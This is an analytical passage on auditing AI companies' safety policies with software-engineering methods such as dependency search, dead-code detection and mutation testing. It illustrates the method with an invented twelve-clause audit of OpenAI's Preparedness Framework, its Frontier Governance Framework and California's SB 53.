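Turning a rule into code can also add decisions that the rule's drafters never made. Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani examined the same housing benefits in *Rules, Computation and Politics* and found three types of programming choices that had gone unnoticed. Lawyers may not catch such choices by reading the code. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a Catala program with a deliberate error. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven spotted the error. The students had only a two-hour introduction, so trained reviewers might do much better.

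The larger obstacle is that Catala suits rules that leave little to judgement. A programmer could encode OpenAI's duty to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk only by asking someone to enter yes or no. The program would apply that answer consistently but couldn't check whether it was right.

Even so, the exercise would probably have helped with the disputed row in OpenAI's framework. A programmer would have had to decide whether to make long-range autonomy a condition for misalignment safeguards. The text couldn't have settled this, so the programmer would have needed to ask the people who wrote it. They could have answered in April 2025, without a model waiting for release.

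## Software dependency analysis applied to safety commitments

Software engineers have the same problem as policy drafters, but on a much larger scale. A change to one file can break another that nobody has opened for years, so engineers have developed ways to find such links in advance. Four of these techniques would also work on a safety policy. The table applies them to the invented company's policy, which promises safeguard S for high-risk models on page 3 and defines "high-risk" on page 9.

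| Technique | What it establishes in software | What it would find in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-dependency search | Which programs use a component | Page 3 relies on the definition on page 9 |
| Change-impact analysis | Which programs would behave differently after a particular edit | The narrower definition ends safeguard S for models that give useful but partial help |
| Dead-code detection | Which code can never run | A promise to pause depends on a test that the company has retired |
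| Mutation testing | Whether any test fails after a small deliberate error | Nobody's checks notice when page 9 changes |

### Searching for what relies on a clause

A reverse-dependency search starts from one component and lists everything that uses it. JavaScript programmers learned its value on 22 March 2016, when Azer Koçulu withdrew left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of text. The company npm, which runs a public registry of JavaScript packages, had just sided with a messaging company in a dispute over the name of another of his packages. According to npm, Koçulu then withdrew the disputed package and 272 others without warning. Many thousands of projects relied on left-pad, often through other packages, and the registry was soon recording hundreds of failures per minute.

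Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but numbered it 1.0.0. Some popular tools relied on a package that specifically requested version 0.0.3, so they kept failing until npm restored the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours. A policy that names the 2025 version of a test could fail in the same way if the test's owner replaced it with a 2026 version.

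npm currently lets an owner remove a package only if no other package in the public registry depends on it. If the package is more than 72 hours old, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Owners who can't remove a package can deprecate it, which keeps it working but warns anyone who installs it. An AI company could similarly keep running an outdated benchmark until every commitment that relied on it had a new trigger.

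The search covers only what is in the registry. When npm first tightened its rules, it gave the example of a consultancy that had built private applications on a public package for years. Those applications did not count as dependents because the consultancy had never published them. A search of an AI company's public documents would also miss its unpublished internal procedures.

### Working out what one edit would change

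A clause can have many dependents, and most edits affect only some of them. If Anthropic corrected a spelling mistake in its definition of "highly capable", a reverse-dependency search would still list every duty that uses the term. A change-impact analysis would show that those duties worked as before. The same analysis of the July 2026 edit to that definition would have shown that the duties had become harder to trigger.

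Engineers don't always have this information either. *Analyzing the Impact of Feature Changes in Linux* (2016) points out that automated tests of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did not systematically account for how users configure it. A change could therefore pass the tests and still break an untested combination of features.

### Finding duties that can never apply

Anyone who builds a Linux kernel chooses from thousands of optional features, and many blocks of code are included only if certain features are switched on. Tartler, Lohmann and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Consistency in Compile-Time–Configurable System Software*, looked for blocks whose conditions did nothing. Their method had three steps:

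1. Translate the rules about which features can be combined into a logical formula, C.
2. Translate the conditions on the blocks of code into a second formula, I.
3. Use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, to run two checks on each block.

```
Dead block:        no solution to  C and I and block
Superfluous test:  no solution to  C and I and parent and not block
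```

The first check finds blocks that no permitted kernel can include. The second finds blocks that every kernel includes whenever it includes the surrounding "parent" block, so the inner condition is unnecessary.

In one example, a memory feature called DISCONTIGMEM could be switched on only together with another, NUMA. Its code still included a separate version for kernels without NUMA, which no kernel could ever use. In another example, the feature was called HOTPLUG_CPU, but the code that freed memory after a processor went offline tested for CPU_HOTPLUG. Since no feature had that name, every kernel left out the code. Correcting the name fixed a critical bug.

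Tartler and colleagues found 1,776 defects in 85,291 conditional blocks. Of these, 1,316 involved names that matched no feature, and 460 involved conflicting conditions. They regarded the total as a lower bound. A complete run took 15 minutes.

Most of these defects did little harm. Tartler and colleagues submitted 123 patches for 364 defects, and kernel developers had confirmed 147 when the paper came out, including 20 as new bugs. Many of the others were leftover code that never ran. A similar search of a policy would give its drafters a list of clauses to reread, many of which would probably be harmless.

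Safety policies can have both kinds of defect. OpenAI's halt clause referred to a "Critical standard" that its framework didn't contain, which resembles a test for a feature that doesn't exist. The kernel now has more than 15,000 configuration options, according to *A Demo of ConfigFix* (2025), while a policy might have only a few dozen duties. A solver would need almost no time to check them, so nearly all the work is in writing the formulas.

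### An audit of twelve clauses

The following audit is this reference's own illustration, and neither OpenAI nor California has endorsed it. It encodes clauses from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF), its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) and SB 53, then applies them to an invented OpenAI model, M. The facts about M stay the same throughout:

| Letter | Fact | True of M? |
|---|---|---|
| H | OpenAI treats the model as High or above in cybersecurity | Yes |
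| K | OpenAI treats it as Critical in cybersecurity | Yes |
| A | OpenAI has found that it has long-range autonomy | No, because nobody has tested for it |
| I | Staff use it on a large scale | Yes |
| X | OpenAI has released it or is releasing it | No |
| W | OpenAI has written a Critical standard | Yes |
| Z | Safeguards that meet the Critical standard are in place | No |
| U | OpenAI judges the remaining risk too high for release | Yes |

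SB 53 applies to M in full, and OpenAI has assessed the risk from M's internal use. The audit ignores EU law.

Three of the clauses are ambiguous, and the starting version uses the stricter reading of each. Rule 3 requires misalignment safeguards whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. Rule 4 requires a misalignment report for every model rated High. Rule 5 keeps the halt in force until the safeguards exist, although the literal wording requires only that OpenAI has specified them.

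| Rule | Source | If | Then OpenAI must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PF | H | Apply security controls at the High standard |
| 2 | PF | H and X | Apply safeguards against misuse |
| 3 | PF | H and I | Apply safeguards against misalignment |
| 4 | PF | H | Write a misalignment safeguards report |
| 5 | PF | K and not Z | Halt further development |
| 6 | PF | K | Sufficiently minimize risk during development |
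| 7 | FGF | U | Not release the model |
| 8 | FGF | not X | Encrypt the weights, restrict access and run the model in isolation by default |
| 9 | SB 53 | A document is OpenAI's statutory framework | Comply with that document |
| 10 | SB 53 | X | Publish a transparency report |
| 11 | SB 53 | OpenAI materially changes its statutory framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
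| 12 | SB 53 | OpenAI has assessed risk from internal use | Send the state a summary |

At the start, the Preparedness Framework is the statutory framework, as it probably was before May 2026. Each of the three edits is then made separately to this starting version:

- Edit 1 adds long-range autonomy to rule 3, so its condition becomes "H and A and I".
- Edit 2 makes the Frontier Governance Framework the statutory framework.
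- Edit 3 lets a written standard end the halt, so the condition of rule 5 becomes "K and not W".

In the results, "state" marks a duty that California can enforce against OpenAI under SB 53, and "company" marks a duty that OpenAI owes only under its own policy.

| Duty for model M | Start | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security controls | State | State | Company | State |
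| 2. Misuse safeguards | Not owed | Not owed | Not owed | Not owed |
| 3. Misalignment safeguards | State | **Not owed** | Company | State |
| 4. Misalignment report | State | State | Company | State |
| 5. Halt | State | State | Company | **Not owed** |
| 6. Safeguards during development | State | State | Company | State |
| 7. No release | Company | Company | State | Company |
| 8. Protection of the weights and isolation | Company | Company | State | Company |
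| 9. Compliance with the framework | State | State | State | State |
| 10. Transparency report | Not owed | Not owed | Not owed | Not owed |
| 11. Justification for the change | Not owed | State, if material | State, if material | State, if material |
| 12. Summary of internal risk | State | State | State | State |

### What each edit did to model M

**Adding long-range autonomy.** After Edit 1, OpenAI no longer has to apply the misalignment safeguards to M, because nobody has tested M for autonomy. Rule 4 still requires OpenAI to report on those safeguards. Before making the edit, the drafters could have found rule 4 by searching for other clauses about misalignment, then decided whether to add the same condition there.

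Edit 1 also creates a dead option in the framework, because OpenAI could no longer meet the misalignment duty by showing that a model lacks long-range autonomy. The Linux code for DISCONTIGMEM without NUMA contains the same logical mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that requires misalignment safeguards at High. The option might still be useful if another category required them too.

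Edit 2 changes the statutory framework. OpenAI's duties stay the same, but California can no longer enforce five of them under SB 53 and can now enforce two others, the bar on release and the measures for protecting the model. A list of OpenAI's duties alone would not show any of these seven changes, so an audit also has to record who can enforce each duty.

**Accepting a written standard.** Edit 3 ends the halt for M. OpenAI must still sufficiently minimize the risk during development. That requirement could stop the same work, but only if OpenAI judges its safeguards inadequate.

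The longer-term effect is larger. In the starting version, OpenAI checks whether suitable safeguards are in place for each Critical model, so the halt can apply many times. After edit 3, once OpenAI has written a cybersecurity standard, the halt can't apply to another cybersecurity model unless OpenAI withdraws the standard, and dead-code detection would flag the clause. OpenAI's real clause, read literally, has the same effect. If the security requirements OpenAI published in August 2026 count as a Critical standard, the halt clause is already dead code for cybersecurity.

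Each edit also triggers rule 11 if it is a material change. OpenAI could avoid that duty by describing edit 1 as a clarification of what the framework had always meant, as it did in February.

If OpenAI made all three edits, California could use SB 53 to enforce the bar on M's release, the protection measures and the reporting duties. It could not enforce the halt, and even OpenAI's own policy would not require misalignment safeguards for M. OpenAI also says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it implements "appropriate" mitigations, which might fill part of the gap. The audit leaves out this promise because it has no definite condition that could go in the table.

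### Whether a check would notice the edits

In mutation testing, an engineer makes a small deliberate error, such as replacing "and" with "or", and reruns the program's tests. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that part of the program. The equivalent of a test for a policy is a scenario, which describes a model and lists the duties the company should owe for it.

A company that tests only a scenario about the most dangerous model imaginable can miss harmful edits. Suppose the model is Critical, has long-range autonomy, is in use everywhere, and has neither a written standard nor adequate safeguards. Edit 1 doesn't change the duties that apply, because the model has long-range autonomy. Edit 3 doesn't change them either, because no standard exists. Both edits would therefore look harmless.

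M exposes both edits because it lacks a finding of autonomy and has a standard without the safeguards. But M isn't enough on its own. If someone deleted rule 2, the promise to guard against misuse, the results for M would stay the same because OpenAI has not released it. A small set of scenarios works better:

| Scenario | Expected result | Change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| High, no finding on autonomy, large-scale internal use | Misalignment safeguards | Edit 1 |
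| Critical, standard written, safeguards unfinished | Halt | Edit 3 |
| High and released to the public | Misuse safeguards and a transparency report | Deletion of rule 2 or 10 |
| Any of these, before May 2026 | California can enforce the Preparedness Framework | Edit 2 |

The most useful scenarios are those where one fact determines whether a duty applies. Drafters can find them by changing each rule's conditions one at a time.

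### Where the method stops

Somebody had to choose a reading for each ambiguous clause before the audit could begin. Three clauses with two readings each produce eight versions of the policy. These versions give eight different lists of duties for M, but they all give the same list for a Critical model with long-range autonomy and every required safeguard in place.

A computer could run every version and show drafters which models the ambiguity affects, but it couldn't determine which version they meant. Tartler and colleagues faced a similar problem because Linux runs on many kinds of processor. They reported a defect only if it appeared on all 22 architectures they modeled. By that standard, neither the option to show a lack of autonomy nor the halt clause is definitely dead, because the audit found that each works under some readings and not others.

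Facts about the world can affect the analysis as much as the clauses do. A model that attacks hardened systems without human help almost certainly has long-range autonomy too. If the encoding included the rule "every Critical model has long-range autonomy", edit 1 would no longer affect M, though it would still affect models rated only High, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could therefore exaggerate the danger of an edit by leaving out that rule, or hide the danger by adding a false one.

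Duties that depend on judgement, such as "sufficiently minimize" in rule 6, are harder to encode. OpenAI says it identifies a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and sets an efficacy threshold, and it promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. An engineer could therefore encode part of the judgement as a rule that triggers a review when a safeguard's score falls below its threshold. Outsiders couldn't run that check without the thresholds, and OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether the safeguards were good enough overall.

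Some of the relevant documents aren't public. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how OpenAI decides whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. OpenAI then analyzes whether it must report the incident. SB 53 defines the incidents OpenAI must report, but if an event didn't count as an incident under the internal plan, OpenAI might never compare it with the statutory definition. An audit of public documents would not detect an edit to that plan, just as npm's search didn't count private applications.

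A policy can also pass every check without protecting anyone. If OpenAI deleted the first eight rules, the remaining four would contain no dead duties or missing definitions. A promise to take "appropriate" steps "where feasible" also has few dependencies that could fail. If companies were graded only on consistency, they would have an incentive to make vaguer promises. Reviews of what a policy requires, such as SaferAI's grading, would still be necessary.

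### Using language models to extract duties

A language model could read a policy and draft the rules and links for a person to check. Explicit references, such as "Appendix C.3", are the easiest links to find, and an ordinary text search can also locate them. Links through defined terms are a little harder, because a policy may use "high-risk" in one place and "dangerous" in another for the same thing. The hardest links to find require interpretation, such as deciding whether a phrase in one column of a table limits a duty in the next.

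One of the main figures in Zhu's 2026 study of framework revisions fell sharply when Zhu rechecked disputed cases, which shows how much can depend on interpretation. Matching a change to the commitment it affects is similar to extracting duties, although the study didn't measure how accurately models extract them.

Missed links are more serious than false ones, because a reviewer can reject a false link but may never learn of a missing one. Suppose a policy has 40 links and a model has a 95% chance of finding each one. It will miss two on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% per link, that chance rises to about 67%. A model could therefore do well on a typical legal reading benchmark and still leave gaps in most of the registers it drafted.

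A fair test would start with policies whose links experts had already listed by hand. Researchers could then plant new links, as in mutation testing, and measure how often a model found explicit references, defined terms and links that depend on interpretation, scoring each type separately. They should also test whether the model recognizes ambiguity. For the disputed cybersecurity row, a model that returned both readings would be more useful than one that confidently returned only one.

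Comparing answers from several models could help, because reviewers could then check the clauses on which the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### A minimum practice

Companies could get much of the benefit without a solver or a language model. A reasonable minimum would be a public register of clauses, a note listing the duties affected by each change, and a set of scenarios to recheck before each change.

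The register would have one entry for each duty. An entry for the disputed misalignment safeguards might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Safeguards against misalignment, High standard |
| Trigger | High cybersecurity capability |
| Scope | Large-scale internal deployment |
| Exit | None stated |
| Relies on | The definition of High, the meaning of "large-scale", and Appendix C.2 |
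| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Legal status | Not in the company's SB 53 framework |
| Published interpretations | System card of February 2026, which adds long-range autonomy |

Filling in the "trigger" field in April 2025 would have raised the question of autonomy, as would writing the row as code. The entry would need updating whenever OpenAI published a new interpretation, even if the framework didn't change.

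The change note would describe the effect on duties as well as the new wording. For OpenAI's February interpretation, an invented note might read:

> We now require misalignment safeguards only for models found to have long-range autonomy. This removes the requirement for High cybersecurity models without that finding. GPT-5.3-Codex is currently the only such model. The misalignment report is unchanged.

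Existing changelogs don't reliably list the duties that a change affects. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework introduced the duty to have misalignment safeguards at High capability, but none of the twelve key changes in its changelog mentions misalignment. OpenAI's legal team oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and could require a list of affected duties before presenting a material update to the supervising boards.

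According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the act requires a justification. A company could also include the list in that justification, or California could make the list mandatory.

The scenarios should include the company's current models and a few invented ones that narrowly meet or miss a condition. Before approving an edit, staff would work out what the company must do in each scenario under the old and new text, and explain every difference. They would record intended differences in the change note and send unintended ones back to the drafters.

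Companies might object to a register because it would probably help critics and state lawyers find violations, and some might respond by promising less. Protecting sensitive procedures would be easier, because a register could name an internal document and the duties that rely on it without publishing the document's contents. The public would then at least know that OpenAI's incident reporting depends on its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and OpenAI could disclose when it changed the plan.
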